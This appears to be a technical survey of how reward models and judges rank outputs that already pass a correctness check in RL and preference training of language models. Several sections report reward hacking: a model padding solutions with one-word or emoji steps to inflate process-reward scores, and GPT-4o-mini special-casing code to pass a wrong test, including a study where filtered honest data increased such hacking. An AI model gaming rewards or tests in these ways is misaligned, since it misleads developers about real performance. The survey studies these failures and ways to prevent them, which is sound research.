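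HERO partly compensates by giving a prompt more weight when the reward model's original scores vary widely and less when they are close together. But the weight multiplies every reward for the prompt by the same number, so standard GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation. The weight can affect training only if the developer applies it after that division or omits the division.

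Tao and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 problems at a time. They tested the models on four sets of problems with easily checked answers and two sets that rule-based checkers handle badly. For those two sets, a language model compared each answer with a reference. Each cell in the table gives the average score on the easily checked sets, then the average on the other two.

| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Filter only | HERO |
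|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixture | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixture | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

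HERO had the best average in every row. Trained on easily checked problems, it beat the filter alone by 3.7 and 9.2 points on Qwen3-4B. This is good evidence that a reward model can improve training when the filter limits its influence. On its own, the same reward model did worse than the filter in half of these comparisons.

### Most of HERO's gain came from ranking failures

HERO breaks ties among the outputs that passed the correctness check and also ranks those that failed. Tao and colleagues tested the two kinds of ranking separately, training Qwen3-4B on easily checked problems. The figures for hard-to-check problems appear to come from only one of the two test sets, HardVerify-Math, so the table uses that set throughout.

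| Outputs the reward model ranks | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (filter only) | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Passing outputs only | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Failed outputs only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both (full HERO) | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking only the passing outputs, the actual tie-break, improved on the filter by just over one point. Ranking only the failures added 3.1 points on the easily checked tests and 7.4 on HardVerify-Math. Small differences between results are weak evidence, since HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems and removing the prompt weights lowered the full method to 60.8 and 69.4. But the advantage from ranking failures is large enough to take seriously.

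One likely reason is that failures still differ in correctness. A strict checker rejects some right answers because of their format, and a reward model can rank these above wrong answers. It can also rank an attempt with one slip above one based on a misunderstanding of the problem. A reward model that has learned to recognise correct mathematics has much less to distinguish among passing outputs.

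A larger reward model didn't change the scores much. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the average on the easily checked tests from 62.0 to 62.8 and lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 71.4. All these tests measured only whether answers were right, not whether ranking the passing outputs made solutions clearer, longer or more repetitive.

### Paying for every step

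In an earlier experiment without this protection, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how judges affect training by adding their scores to a correctness reward for mathematics problems. The paper, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing outputs within a group. The division that magnifies bonuses in GRPO therefore did not affect the main results.

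They tried two kinds of judge. The first, an outcome model, gave the whole solution one score for how likely it was to be correct. Adding this score to the correctness reward made almost no difference to accuracy on the MATH benchmark, which was 30.57% with the score and 30.58% without it. They suggest that an estimate of correctness adds little when the true answer is already available.

The other judge, a process reward model, scored each reasoning step. Adding its scores to the reward reduced the accuracy of the model being trained to 11.16% after one pass through the training data, below its 24.90% before training. That model had learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, steps such as "ready" and "nothing" each received a score between 0.12 and 0.20.

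The reward was a weighted sum, with weight 1 on each step score and 5 on correctness. At an average of 0.15 per empty step, 34 empty steps add more reward than a correct answer. A hard gate would have stopped a padded wrong solution from beating a correct one, but among correct solutions, the most padded would still have scored highest. A bounded bonus would limit the reward for padding, but when every solution in a group passes, GRPO would scale that small bonus back up to full weight.

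Gao and colleagues found two repairs that make padding unprofitable. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and an empty step that scores 0.15 gets −0.75, so extra steps cannot raise the total. The second repair, Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the score of the next step. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the correctness reward already applies to it.

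If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, Delta gives the four steps rewards of 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0, which add up to 0.9 before the correctness reward. The later scores cancel, so this total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. Each step is still credited for its own quality, because the rewards from that step to the end add up to its score plus the correctness reward.

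Clip alone reached 30.30%, Delta alone 30.68%, and the two together 31.44%. Gao and colleagues then compared the combination with rewarding correctness alone on six models. When the models sampled their answers on MATH, the combination scored 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points higher on all six. When they always chose the most likely next token, it scored less than one point higher on five models and 0.4 points lower on the sixth. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but adding the judge improved accuracy only a little over rewarding correctness alone.

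### Judges that select equally well can train differently

Testing a judge by having it choose among finished outputs can mislead a developer about how well it will work in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found this with two judges of coding agents' work, A and B. Using A to select among attempts raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5. When the judges supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, training with A improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

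Selection depends only on which attempt gets the top score, but training uses the scores of all the attempts, so Shum and colleagues measured two other properties. The first is AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random successful attempt above a random unsuccessful one. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The second is calibration, or how closely scores match actual success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. A's average calibration error was about a third of B's.

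Ranking probably matters more than calibration in group-relative training. If a judge overrates every attempt at a problem by 0.2, subtracting the group's mean removes the error. Errors that change the order of attempts, or the relative distances between them, still affect the advantages. AUC measures ranking, but it also reflects differences between problems, which cancel within a group. Calibration and AUC both test a judge on right against wrong answers, so neither shows how well it breaks ties among correct ones.

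Their final judge, SWE-RM, gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1, which they add to a reward from the tests:

- 1 + score if the patch passes the tests
- 0 + score if the patch fails
- −0.5 + score if the agent does not finish

A passing patch always gets at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the judge cannot rank a failing patch above a passing one. But the range of rewards for passing patches is ten times as wide as in HERO's setting for easily checked problems. Suppose three patches pass with rewards of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.1, and a fourth fails with 0.9. The mean is 1.45, and the third patch gets an advantage of −0.67 even though it passed. Ranking every correct output above every wrong one therefore doesn't guarantee that training encourages all the correct ones, even when the group contains both kinds.

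The combined reward still gave the best results, solving 54.8% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The table shows results on four other benchmarks, including those from a run with a poorly calibrated judge trained on only 5,000 examples.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
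| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The harm the poor judge did without tests doesn't show how much harm it could do as a tie-breaker. The gain from the combined reward may also come more from ranking failures than from ranking passes, as in HERO. Shum and colleagues did not test the two separately, and they removed training problems that were too easy or too hard, which would have reduced the number of all-pass groups.

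### Using the judge only when everything fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) takes the opposite approach to tie-breaking, using a process reward model only when every output in a group fails. If some pass and some fail, it trains on correctness alone. If all of them pass, it does not use the reward model, because the paper considers those problems already solved.

All-fail groups are common when problems are hard for the model. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no right answer to 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset, and after one pass of ordinary GRPO it still produced none for 39.9%. On a harder dataset, the share of problems with no right answer fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

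In an all-fail group, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantages. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every credit in the group, or multiplying every credit by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A habit that raises every output's credits equally therefore isn't rewarded. However, an output could still benefit from padding if it has more positively scored steps than the others in its group.

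The gate made a large difference to the results. The table gives average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with correctness only | 24.8% |
| Judge's combined step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Judge's combined step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

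On a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised the average benchmark score from 42.0% with ordinary GRPO to 43.6%. About 70% of that gain came from a single benchmark, AMC, so the average makes the improvement look broader than it was.

Agrawal and colleagues also checked for reward hacking by scoring outputs with a second process reward model not used in training. On a set of hard problems, outputs from the model trained on the combined step scores averaged 0.51 with the training judge and 0.03 with the second judge. VeriGate's outputs averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both methods had a correctness reward of just under 0.02, so the much higher score that the training judge gave the combined method did not reflect more correct answers.

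VeriGate and the HERO ablation suggest that a judge helps a model solve more problems mainly by ranking the model's failed outputs. The main remaining reason to rank passing outputs is to improve quality that the correctness check doesn't measure, and none of these experiments measured it either.

### A length penalty on correct answers

Length is a useful test case because a program can measure it exactly. Training often makes answers longer than necessary, and some developers respond by penalising length only when an answer is correct. This works like a tie-break in which the judge always favours the shorter answer.

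Li and colleagues tested one such method at two penalty strengths, 0.01 and 0.2. The table compares the two versions with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, GR3, after 800 training steps. AIME 2024 is a set of competition problems, and MATH500 is much easier.

| Method | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
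| Penalty on correct answers, 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers, 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The penalty applied only to correct answers, yet it reduced accuracy on MATH500 by 11 points at the lower strength and 27 at the higher one. The correctness check covers outputs the model has already produced, but a training update also changes its later outputs. Rewarding the shortest correct answers can teach a model to reason less, which may cause it to fail on other problems.

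Making the penalty twenty times weaker lengthened the answers to MATH500 only slightly, from 1,265 tokens to 1,349. One would expect this if all-pass groups had cancelled most of the difference in strength. Such groups are also more common on easy problems, which may be why accuracy fell on MATH500 but not on AIME. Li and colleagues say that methods of this kind can favour shallow reasoning on easier benchmarks.

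GR3 multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer:

reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

An incorrect answer has R = 0, so it gains nothing by being short. The penalty also adapts to the problem, because it depends on each answer's length relative to the group's average instead of a fixed limit. With α at 0.5, a correct answer 20% shorter than average gets a reward of 0.71, and one 20% longer gets 0.63.

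Multiplication alone doesn't solve the all-pass problem, because when every R is 1, dividing by the standard deviation still magnifies the remaining differences in length. Li and colleagues also adjust α so that the penalty doesn't reverse the advantages of typical high-quality answers. They don't try to protect every good answer, which would be impossible in an all-pass group. The advantages there add up to zero, so encouraging some correct answers means discouraging others. GR3's better results show that a length tie-break can work, but that its exact form matters.

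### Changing how training scales rewards

A more direct fix is to change the division. The table uses the earlier two groups of four and shows the difference in advantage between a passing output with a bonus of +0.01 and one with a bonus of −0.01. For batch-level scaling, these two groups are the whole batch.

| Scaling rule | Mixed group | All-pass group |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 0.035 | 1.73 |
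| Add 0.1 to that standard deviation first | 0.030 | 0.18 |
| Don't divide | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Skip all-pass groups | 0.035 | None |

Without the division, a difference in reward counts equally in both groups, and the developer can weaken the tie-break by shrinking the bonus. Agrawal and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division. Dr. GRPO averaged 26.6% across their benchmarks, and ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%. The gain can't be credited to better tie-breaking, because that run had no judge and Dr. GRPO also changes how training accounts for answer length.

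*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the division because it magnifies noise in detailed rewards. Its method, DARLING, uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers are essentially the same, and gives higher rewards to answers that differ from the rest of the group. On mathematics problems, it multiplies this diversity score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so diversity affects the rewards of correct answers only.

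For example, if three of four correct answers are equivalent and the fourth is different, their diversity scores are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Their advantages are −0.17, −0.17, −0.17 and +0.5 without the division, and would be three times as large with it. On competition mathematics, DARLING improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts. A tie-break can therefore improve correctness indirectly, by keeping the model from relying on one approach. The method changed both the reward and the scaling, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

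Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's mean as usual, but divides by the standard deviation across many prompts. This works well when the batch contains enough mixed groups. If only one group in ten is mixed, the difference in the example rises from 0.053 to about 0.12. The original problem returns if every group is all-pass, because the difference then rises to nearly 2.

Skipping all-pass groups removes the judge's influence where it is strongest. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect and samples others in their place. It averaged 24.6% in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, about the same as ordinary GRPO, but that run had no judge either. With a judge, skipping these groups would leave the tie-break as a small correction in mixed groups, so the model would learn little from the judge about which correct answers are better, even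 if the judge were good at telling them apart.

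## Training on correct outputs that a judge has ranked

Developers can also use a judge to choose training examples. They collect outputs that passed the filter, use the judge to rank them, and train the model to produce more outputs like the highest-ranked ones. The model's outputs then continue to reflect the judge's preferences after the developers stop running the judge.

### How ranked outputs become training data

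Training a model on its own correct outputs goes back to STaR, a 2022 method by Eric Zelikman and colleagues. A language model wrote out its reasoning for a set of problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on the reasoning that had led to right answers. STaR checked only the final answer and had no judge to rank the reasoning, so a lucky guess that was right counted as much as careful reasoning.

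With a judge, the developer can keep only the highest-scoring correct output for each problem, or keep them all and give the higher-scoring ones more weight. Another option is to form preference pairs in which both answers are correct and the judge's scores decide which is "chosen" and which is "rejected". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, by minimising

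loss = −log σ(β × (C − R))

Here C is how much the log-probability of the chosen answer has changed since training began, and R is the same for the rejected answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss falls as C increases relative to R. The formula doesn't depend on whether the rejected answer was wrong, so DPO pushes the model away from a rejected answer that is correct just as it would from an incorrect one.

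This can do harm when the two answers are equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation, while versions of DPO that assign an explicit probability to ties avoided this decline. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend much more on the quality of the chosen answers than on that of the rejected ones. If that holds for correct answers too, the judge's choice of winner matters more than its choice of loser.

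Developers usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which serves as the rejected answer. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that this works less well as the number of samples grows, and that a rejected answer about two standard deviations below the mean score works better. With eight samples and normally distributed scores, the lowest score averages only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the problem should mostly affect pools of more than about 25 samples. Those experiments did not limit the candidates to correct answers.

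### Two scores for equally correct solutions

Gwak and Ritter provide the most direct test of training on ranked correct outputs. Their judges are two formulas that use only the model's own next-token probabilities.

The first, self-certainty, measures how strongly the model favours some next tokens over others. At each position, it takes the 25 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates

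certainty = −(1/25) × Σ log p_j − log 25

This is zero if all 25 tokens are equally likely, and it grows as the probability concentrates on a few of them. A solution's score is the average over its tokens.

The other score measures how the model's uncertainty changes during a solution. It is based on the average entropy in each of 32 equal parts of the solution. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible. One measurement is how much these averages vary over the whole solution, and the other is how smoothly they change from one part to the next. Each measurement is converted to a rank between 0 and 1, and the score is the product of the two ranks. A solution ranked 0.9 on both gets 0.81, while one ranked 1.0 and 0.5 gets only 0.5. A solution would score well if the model started out uncertain and gradually became more confident. The formula follows earlier work by Gwak and others,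 who found this pattern in successful reasoning.

### Which solutions an outside judge preferred

Before any training, Gwak and Ritter tested whether the scores pick better solutions than chance. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The researchers kept the correct solutions and compared the one each score ranked first with a random pick. GPT-6 Luna rated these selections from 1 to 5 on validity, sufficient justification, consistency and relevance, with no information about how each had been chosen.

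Self-certainty's picks beat the random tie-break's picks more often than they lost to them, by 13.2 percentage points for the smaller model and 11.7 for the larger one. The entropy score's picks lost more often than they won, by 7.7 and 0.5 points. More than half of the comparisons were ties, either because the two methods picked the same solution or because the two solutions' ratings had the same total.

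In the direct comparison, self-certainty led the entropy score by 22.0 and 15.4 points. The entropy score's picks did better on relevance, which includes avoiding repetition, but worse on most other criteria. The average differences in quality were small, at 0.58 and 0.34 on a scale from 4 to 20. A single language model supplied all the ratings, and people might have rated the solutions differently. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a score that takes little compute can pick better solutions than chance among those that have passed a correctness filter.

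### Which solutions trained better models

The training results reversed that order. Gwak and Ritter had Qwen3-1.7B write eight solutions to each of 706 problems from past AIME competitions, and kept only complete, correct solutions. For weighted fine-tuning, they used 2,967 solutions. If a problem had m correct solutions, each one got

weight = m × exp(2 × score) / (sum of exp(2 × score) over all m)

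Four solutions with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 would get weights of 1.90, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.38. The weights for each problem average 1, so scoring changes how much the model learns from each solution without giving any problem more influence overall. In the control, every solution had a weight of 1.

For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct solutions to each problem, which produced 413 pairs. For the control, they used the same problems but picked two correct solutions at random and randomly labeled one as "chosen". Before DPO, all these models had the same short round of fine-tuning on correct solutions.

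The table shows each method's gain over the original model, which averaged 25.91% on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions.

| How the researchers ranked correct solutions | Preference pairs | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| At random, or with equal weights | +1.87 | +1.65 |
| Self-certainty | +0.91 | +2.23 |
| Entropy score | +3.12 | +3.58 |

The entropy score did best with both methods, although the outside judge had rated its top-ranked solutions lower. Preference pairs ranked by self-certainty did worse than pairs ranked at random. A developer who compared the two scores by reading their top-ranked solutions would probably have chosen the worse one for training.

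However, chance could explain much of the difference. The entropy score's lead over equal weights was 1.93 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.44. Its lead over random pairs was 1.25 points, with an interval from −0.90 to 3.47, so the true effect could be zero or negative. These averages count each benchmark equally, although one has 30 problems and another has 272. If every problem counts equally instead, the leads shrink to 0.98 and 0.79 points, and both intervals include zero.

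The smallest benchmarks had a large effect. About 60% of the 1.93-point lead came from AIME 2026, where the model trained with entropy weights got 59 of 150 attempts right and the control got 52. Most of the lead over random pairs came from seven extra right answers on another competition, HMMT. The intervals also exclude variation between training runs.

Gwak and Ritter hypothesize that self-certainty may concentrate training on patterns the model already produces confidently, leaving it less to learn, whereas the entropy score may pick successful solutions that a confidence score would rank low. They used different problems for the ratings and the training, so the results don't show that any particular low-rated solution was a better training example.

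### The same scores in online training

In their reinforcement learning runs, Gwak and Ritter trained on the 30 AIME 2026 problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer and using the same two scores as bonuses. The table gives average accuracy on the same four benchmarks, one of which is the set of 30 training problems.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.91% | 38.61% |
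| Majority answer only | 25.51% | 39.59% |
| Majority answer and random scores | 26.00% | Not tested |
| Majority answer and self-certainty | 27.54% | 37.81% |
| Majority answer and entropy score | 27.59% | 39.59% |

Both scores helped the smaller model by about the same amount. On the larger model, the entropy score only matched training on the majority answer alone, and self-certainty made the model worse than before training. On the three benchmarks the smaller model had not trained on, the entropy score led the majority answer alone by 1.22 points (interval −0.25 to 2.85) and random scores by 1.23 (−0.06 to 2.54).

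Group-relative training largely cancels the size of a bonus in all-pass groups, so Gwak and Ritter also ran their shuffled control on the entropy bonuses. On the three benchmarks with results for this control, training on the majority answer alone averaged 31.6%, the shuffled bonuses 33.5% and the real bonuses 33.8%, so shuffling preserved almost nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding variation to the rewards, and little from the judge's judgments of particular solutions.

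Which of the two scores did better also depended on the training data. After online training on a different set of problems, S1K, the model trained with self-certainty averaged 30.3% on the four benchmarks, compared with 29.6% for the entropy score and 28.6% for the majority answer alone. Self-certainty also did slightly better on tests of following instructions in the main experiment. Averaging the entropy score's two ranks instead of multiplying them raised the larger model's accuracy on HMMT from 13.9% to 23.0%, a bigger change than any caused by switching between the two scores.

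### Labelling tied answers at random

The coin-toss pairs raised the model's average score by 1.87 points even though their labels contained no information about quality. All of that gain came from AIME, where the model gave 12 more right answers in 150 attempts, so the improvement may be due to chance. The round of fine-tuning before DPO may also have helped a little.

Random labels could be useful, though. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* recommends adding pairs of equally good outputs to preference data and labelling them at random, or including each pair twice with opposite labels. This is meant to stop a model from relying on features that correlate with quality in the training data but don't cause it.

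As with reward models, evenly split labels push the gap between tied answers towards zero. For example, if the model prefers the longer of two tied answers by 2 in log-odds, a label favouring the shorter answer lowers that preference about seven times as strongly as a label favouring the longer one raises it. A judge that always labels the longer answer "chosen" instead keeps strengthening the preference.

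The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to recommend hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as street numbers almost perfectly tracked which hotel was better. After ordinary DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on data with the same correlations, but only 64% of the time when the correlations were reversed. Adding 30% more pairs, all near-ties with very different irrelevant details, raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on the other data unchanged. Adding near-ties with similar irrelevant details instead raised accuracy on the reversed data only to 77%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

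This supports breaking ties at random when the outputs will become training data. If a developer instead uses a judge that irrelevant features influence even slightly, its labels could strengthen the model's reliance on those features, whereas random labels would reduce it. The case for random labels is less clear when correct answers still differ in quality, because they discard whatever the judge gets right. The hotel test was also artificial, and its designers knew which details mattered. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) extends the idea for developers who can train on only a limited number of ties, by choosing those that should most reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features.

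### Typicality bias

People's preferences can also favour an answer simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason why trained models repeat themselves. They describe the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real merit and p(y) is its probability under a base model, meaning one that has not yet learned from preferences. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit to text that the base model finds likely.

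The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, more typical wording predicted higher helpfulness ratings, with α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. Because the answers in each pair match on correctness, they resemble outputs that have all passed a correctness check. But typical wording may also be easier to understand, so some of the effect could reflect differences in quality that the correctness ratings missed.

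The next step is to work out what this does to a model in training. Preference training usually tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(α × log p(y)/β), which equals p(y)^(α/β). Ignoring the noise, the new probability is therefore proportional to

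p(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Training then breaks the tie by typicality, raising each answer's original probability to the power γ and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a common setting that Gwak and Ritter also used for DPO, γ is 7. Suppose the base model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. Training raises the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.5^7, or about 17, so the split becomes about 94/6. A stronger penalty for leaving the base model weakens the effect. With β at 0.5, γ is 2.2 and the split is 71/29.

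These figures illustrate the mechanism but are less reliable as estimates of its size, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token log-likelihoods, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to how typical the average token is, the extra exponent for an answer must be divided by its length. For two answers of 200 tokens each, γ would then be about 1.03, and a 60/40 split would hardly change.

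Trained models often return to the same output. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same flat-tyre joke. Some variety remains, though. When the researchers asked for five responses with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A developer could use such a prompt to get more varied candidates into an approved pool, but a judge that prefers typical answers might still choose the familiar ones.

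### Repeated rounds of selection

The effects of selection build up if a developer trains a model on a judge's picks, samples new outputs from it and selects again. In the earlier length example, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with length. If the model reproduced its training data exactly, training on the higher-scoring half of the answers would raise the average length from 300 tokens to about 348 and reduce the standard deviation from 100 to about 88. The next round would select from these longer, less varied answers.

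*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses many rounds of selection and training, using a normal distribution as the model. In each round, a verifier keeps the samples closest to its standard for a good output, and the model learns from them. The intended setting is organisations such as hospitals, whose verifiers have only local data, but the mathematics also covers selection by preference.

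Earlier work suggested that developers can avoid losing diversity by adding each round's outputs to the existing data instead of replacing it. With 200 unselected samples per round, about 99% of the original variance survives in the long run. Qiao and colleagues prove that selection removes this protection. As the rounds continue, the average output approaches the verifier's ideal and the variance falls towards zero, at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds.

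In a simple case, the average output is already ideal and the verifier keeps the half of the outputs closest to it, which has only 14% of the original variance. If each round replaces the previous data, 2% of the variance remains after two rounds. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the variance still shrinks but more slowly, with about 14% remaining after ten rounds.

The proof assumes a fixed ideal and a starting point close to it. A judge that always prefers longer answers has no such ideal, so its picks might keep getting longer instead of settling on one length. Losing variance doesn't show that the judge chose badly, because selecting towards the best possible answer would also reduce variety. Losing variety is most dangerous when several approaches are equally good, or when rare ones will be useful later. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by building a shared reference from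 several organisations' data, which gave the verifier a broader standard for good outputs.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning need not reduce diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure how often two responses to the same prompt match, or how similar they are, and divide this by the same figure for human responses. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On programming problems, four models began with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people and others less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Fine-tuning on survey answers also brought all four models' ratios close to 1.

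They also prove that the difference in matching probability between a model and its target data is at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that learns its training data well enough must therefore have nearly the same diversity as those data. This is compatible with the loss of diversity that Qiao and colleagues describe, because Skobelev and colleagues used human solutions and survey answers that no judge had ranked. If a judge had first narrowed the data, successful fine-tuning would have reproduced the narrower range.

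### Hacking learned from outputs without hacks

A filter can also miss problems even when no judge has ranked the outputs. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) made a model more likely to cheat by training it only on solutions that didn't cheat. The experiment had no tie-break, so it doesn't measure the effect of a judge's preferences.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short coding problems with several test cases, one of which expected a wrong result. To pass that test, a program had to special-case the input, which means returning the expected output without solving the problem. The instructions encouraged the model to special-case, and it did 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language model to remove the special-cased ones. They then searched the remaining answers by hand and removed two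 or three special-cased answers that the language model had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

They then deleted the encouragement to cheat from the training prompts, a change they call re-contextualization, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased its code significantly more often than before training. When they kept the original instructions in the prompts, training on the same answers made it hack less.

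The reasoning before each answer probably explains this. The filter checked only the final code, but the model mentioned the tests in half the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one case, it noticed that a test for finding the smallest of three numbers expected the wrong result. It considered adding a special case to work around this, then wrote the correct function. Training on that example rewards the honest code, but it also teaches the model to think about special-casing when nobody has suggested it.

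Readers of the study objected that such traces in the reasoning make the result less surprising, because only the final answers were free of hacks. Several asked for an experiment that trains on the code without the reasoning, which would test this explanation, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable. They did check whether the effect depended on hidden statistical patterns in GPT-4o-mini's outputs that only that model could learn from. The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, so these patterns can't be the whole explanation.

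The effect also depends on how often a model already cheats. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked frequently before this training, and training on the altered prompts made them hack less. But every model tested still hacked more than it did after training on the same answers with the original prompts. One reader suggested that the honest final answers matter more in models that already think about cheating, because those models learn little new from the reasoning.

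Another objection is to the claim that the honest data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that all contained hacks. The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as their answers. Ordinary training kept the instructions that encouraged cheating, so the model may have learned to cheat mainly when told to. Azarbal and colleagues think training on honest data is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

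A tie-break might have helped here. A reader proposed choosing, for each problem, an honest answer whose reasoning didn't mention the tests. One of the researchers predicted that if this halved the mentions, the effect would shrink by about 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models. A judge that preferred reasoning about how to pass tests would presumably strengthen the effect, even though every final answer would still pass the filter.

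A later paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, changes the prompt in the opposite direction. It generates outputs with instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as if the instructions had permitted misbehaviour. The model learns to behave well even when a prompt would allow it to cheat. This reduced sycophancy and special-casing, and stopped models from overfitting an evaluator's criteria at the expense of chat quality. The last result is the most relevant to tie-breaking because it suggests that developers can limit what a model learns from a flawed judge without correcting the judge.

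## Self-critique when the model judges its own passing outputs

In most of the experiments so far, one model wrote the outputs and a separate model judged them. A developer can avoid building a second model by having the first one judge its own outputs. Self-certainty is a simple version of this that scores a solution by the model's own token probabilities. In self-critique, the model reads its outputs and picks the best one or describes what is wrong with them.

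### From drafts to a ranking

After the correctness check discards a coding model's failing patches, the developer prompts the same model to judge the rest, for example by listing each patch's faults or choosing the better of two. The system uses the answers to rank the patches, then returns the top one, rewards it or saves it as training data.

Some systems also have the model revise a patch in response to its own criticism. The revised patch is a new output, so the filter has to check it again. Suppose each revision breaks a correct patch 5% of the time, and the tests miss a fifth of the breakages. If the system keeps every revision that passes, each round adds about a 1% chance of turning a correct patch into a false pass. Over ten rounds the chance is almost 10%, unless a later revision fixes the patch.

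### What changes when writer and judge share weights

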